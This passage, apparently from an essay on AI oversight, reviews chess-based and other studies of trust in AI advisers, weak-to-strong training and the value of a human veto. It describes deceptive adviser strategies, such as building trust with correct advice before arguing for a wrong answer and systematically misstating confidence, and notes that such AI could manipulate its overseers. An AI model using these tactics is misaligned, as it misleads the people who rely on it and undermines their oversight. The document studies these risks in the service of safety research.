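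People can also make the opposite mistake and trust a persuasive adviser too much. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had undergraduates answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a language model. In one experiment, with 420 participants, the model was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and very confidently. Some participants received a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

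| Type of advice | Participants learned the correct answers | Switched after four correct answers from the model | Switched after four wrong answers from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Participants who never learned the correct answers did not become more sceptical of a model that had been wrong every time. Feedback helped participants resist that model, but it also made them much more likely to believe a wrong answer from the model that had been right before. With around 50 people in each group, the difference between 67% and 38% is about three standard errors. Giving correct advice before a wrong answer is the betrayal strategy that nobody had the chance to use in the first Deception Chess game.

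In an earlier experiment in the series, the final questions were ones participants were unsure about, and the model argued for the right answer about half the time. After the conversation, participants' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. They also could not tell whether a model that kept being wrong was making honest mistakes or trying to mislead them.

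An overseer could ask the adviser how confident it is. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that a strong program that cannot detect when its analysis is unreliable may be less useful than one with well-calibrated confidence. But the program also has to report its confidence truthfully. *The Confidence Game* (2026) analyses a two-period game in which the adviser has an incentive to misstate its confidence. In tests, a current language model misstated its confidence at nearly every level of belief, always in the same direction. This removed most of the benefit of delegating to it, and even a sophisticated user could not recover most of the lost information.

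### Explanations and agreement

If an explanation only makes advice more persuasive, people will follow both good and bad advice more often. To improve their judgement, the explanation has to help them tell good advice from bad.

In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) tested this by asking participants to judge whether short news items were true or false. A program gave its verdict, and some participants also saw which words had influenced it most. When the program was wrong, people in both groups ended up agreeing with it about 61% of the time, so highlighting the words did not clearly protect them from its mistakes. Overall, the program's advice did not improve accuracy.

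For chess, the best evidence of real improvement comes from *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (Das and Chernova, 2020), in which 60 non-experts played simple endgames on three consecutive days. Each day, they played three games without help, three with any guidance their group received, and three more without help. One group never got guidance, and another saw the best move highlighted. A third also saw a reason for the move, taken from the terms in Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety. The fourth group's reasons could also mention imminent captures, checks and checkmates.

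In the unaided games, only the fourth group did significantly better than the group without guidance. It also won more than the group that saw only the best moves, but the average quality of its moves was not significantly higher. The two groups with explanations did not differ significantly, although from the second day members of the fourth group felt more strongly that they were improving.

These players went beyond agreeing with the advice and learned something they could use on their own. They may simply have learned to look for checkmate, which helps in endgames that White could win within a few moves. The advice was always good, so the experiment did not test whether explanations help people reject a bad move. Stockfish's current neural network has no such ready-made terms to turn into explanations.

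Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, found that stronger chess players had less trust than weaker ones in a program that explained its advice. They conclude that explanations matter a great deal to experts and may be overrated for beginners. But lower trust is an improvement only if people reject more of the bad advice, and the Lebanese tournament players rejected a lot of advice that was good.

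Language models can now write explanations that contain real chess knowledge. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), models produced "motifs", features that a position either has or lacks. The researchers gave sets of ten motifs to a very simple evaluator and checked how often it ranked Stockfish's best move above a worse one. It did so more often with sets that generalised better (a correlation of 0.66). This is a good check that the motifs are relevant to strong play, but it involved no human readers, who might find a correct motif unhelpful or believe a wrong one.

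A program can also point out where a decision matters without recommending a move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* with about 300 chess players, including 36 with official master titles. At critical moments, the program either showed the best move or only warned the player to pay close attention. Showing the move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. After a warning alone, they played better on later moves too. For experts, the warning provided more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the move.

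Warnings show a person when to spend time on a decision and leave the choice with them. But a program cannot warn about a problem it has missed. For example, KataGo would not warn anyone about a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluated as safe.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

An overseer could also try to shape a program during training instead of judging each of its moves. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied "weak-to-strong generalisation", in which a strong language model learns from the answers of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for a human teacher, and the hope is that the strong student will work out what the teacher was aiming at without copying its mistakes. Chess puzzles were one of the tasks. The usual measure is

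(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

where the student's best score comes from training on correct answers. A result of 1 means that the weak teaching lost nothing, and 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher. On the chess puzzles, students recovered little of the gap when the teacher was much weaker.

Later results have been mixed. On difficult mathematics problems in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the teacher scored 23.8%, the student 27.2%, and the same student trained on correct answers 33.2%. The student therefore recovered 36% of the gap between its teacher's score and the score it reached with correct answers. On easier problems it recovered only about 7%, and when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, the student did worse than its teacher.

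*Trust Functions* (2026) reports nearly lossless results from a method that learns when to trust the weak teacher. Its tests include chess puzzles, in which the model reads a list of the pieces and must name the best move. This is impressive progress since 2023, but the puzzles have known answers, which the researchers used to measure success. If only the program could solve the problems, the person overseeing it could not check this way whether the training had worked.

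### Whether a veto is worth keeping

A human veto can be worthwhile even if it makes the team weaker on average, because it may prevent a rare disaster. Suppose a program proposes something disastrous with a small probability r, causing damage D if it goes ahead. A person vetoes a share c of these proposals and a share f of the sound ones, and each veto of a sound proposal costs L. When disasters are rare, the veto helps if

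c / f > L / (r × D)

The left side is how many times more likely the person is to veto a disaster than a sound proposal. This extends the earlier override threshold to cases where rare mistakes are much more serious than ordinary ones.

In an invented chess example, where a point is again one hundredth of a game, vetoing a good proposal loses 4 points, and one proposal in 10,000 loses a whole game, or 100 points. For the veto to break even, the person would have to be 400 times more likely to veto the disastrous proposal than a good one, which is nearly impossible. If the disaster were instead as bad as losing 200 games, being twice as likely would be enough. People who want to keep the veto are usually thinking of cases like the second, and the poor record of human overrides in chess does not refute their view.

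The opposing position is that a person who cannot tell good proposals from bad has only a nominal veto. If c and f are equal, the veto fails in the second example too. Existing experiments give little reason for confidence that c is even twice f. In the knee-scan study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians who disagreed with the program were only about 1.1 times as likely to keep their own answer when the program was wrong as when it was right. Disasters may be easier to recognise than the ordinary errors in that study, but in the study by Jones and colleagues, participants who never learned the correct answers were no better at resisting a model that was always wrong.

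A veto may also become less effective as programs improve. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with an AI's help. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse one stayed more alert. A nominal veto can then do harm if, because of it, others believe someone is checking and drop more reliable safeguards.

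The case for a veto is strongest when a disaster is easy to recognise and refusing is safe. KataGo's threatened rings are an example, for someone who knows to look for them. When disastrous proposals look like good ones, the veto needs testing before anyone relies on it. An organisation could test it by mixing known bad proposals with real ones and recording how often people veto each kind.

### Where games mislead

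Some features of games make oversight look easier than it is elsewhere. Chess has fixed rules and a clear score, so the overseer never has to ask whether winning is what they want. Players can also analyse a disputed move with an engine afterwards and learn whether their veto was right. Jones and colleagues point out that people who use AI for advice about careers or diets may wait a long time for feedback that is hard to interpret, and in some areas never get any.

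Chess players can settle a disagreement by playing out both moves. In the forum discussion of Deception Chess, one reader suggested having the advisers play full games against each other before every move. Zane would not have allowed it, because nobody could safely test a plan for controlling a powerful AI beforehand to see whether it ended in disaster.

Other features of chess make human oversight look worse than it may be in other fields. A lost game does no lasting harm, so an experiment that counts only points captures almost none of a veto's value in preventing catastrophes. A chess player who rejects a move must also make another before the clock runs out, whereas a doctor or an engineer can often wait, ask a colleague or choose a reversible option, and may have information that the program lacks.

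Miller and colleagues acknowledged that practice with a chess oracle in their test would not prepare anyone for an AI that could manipulate its overseers into acting against their own interests. They also worried that AI developers who outsmarted a dishonest chess adviser might conclude that they could safely handle a much more powerful system.
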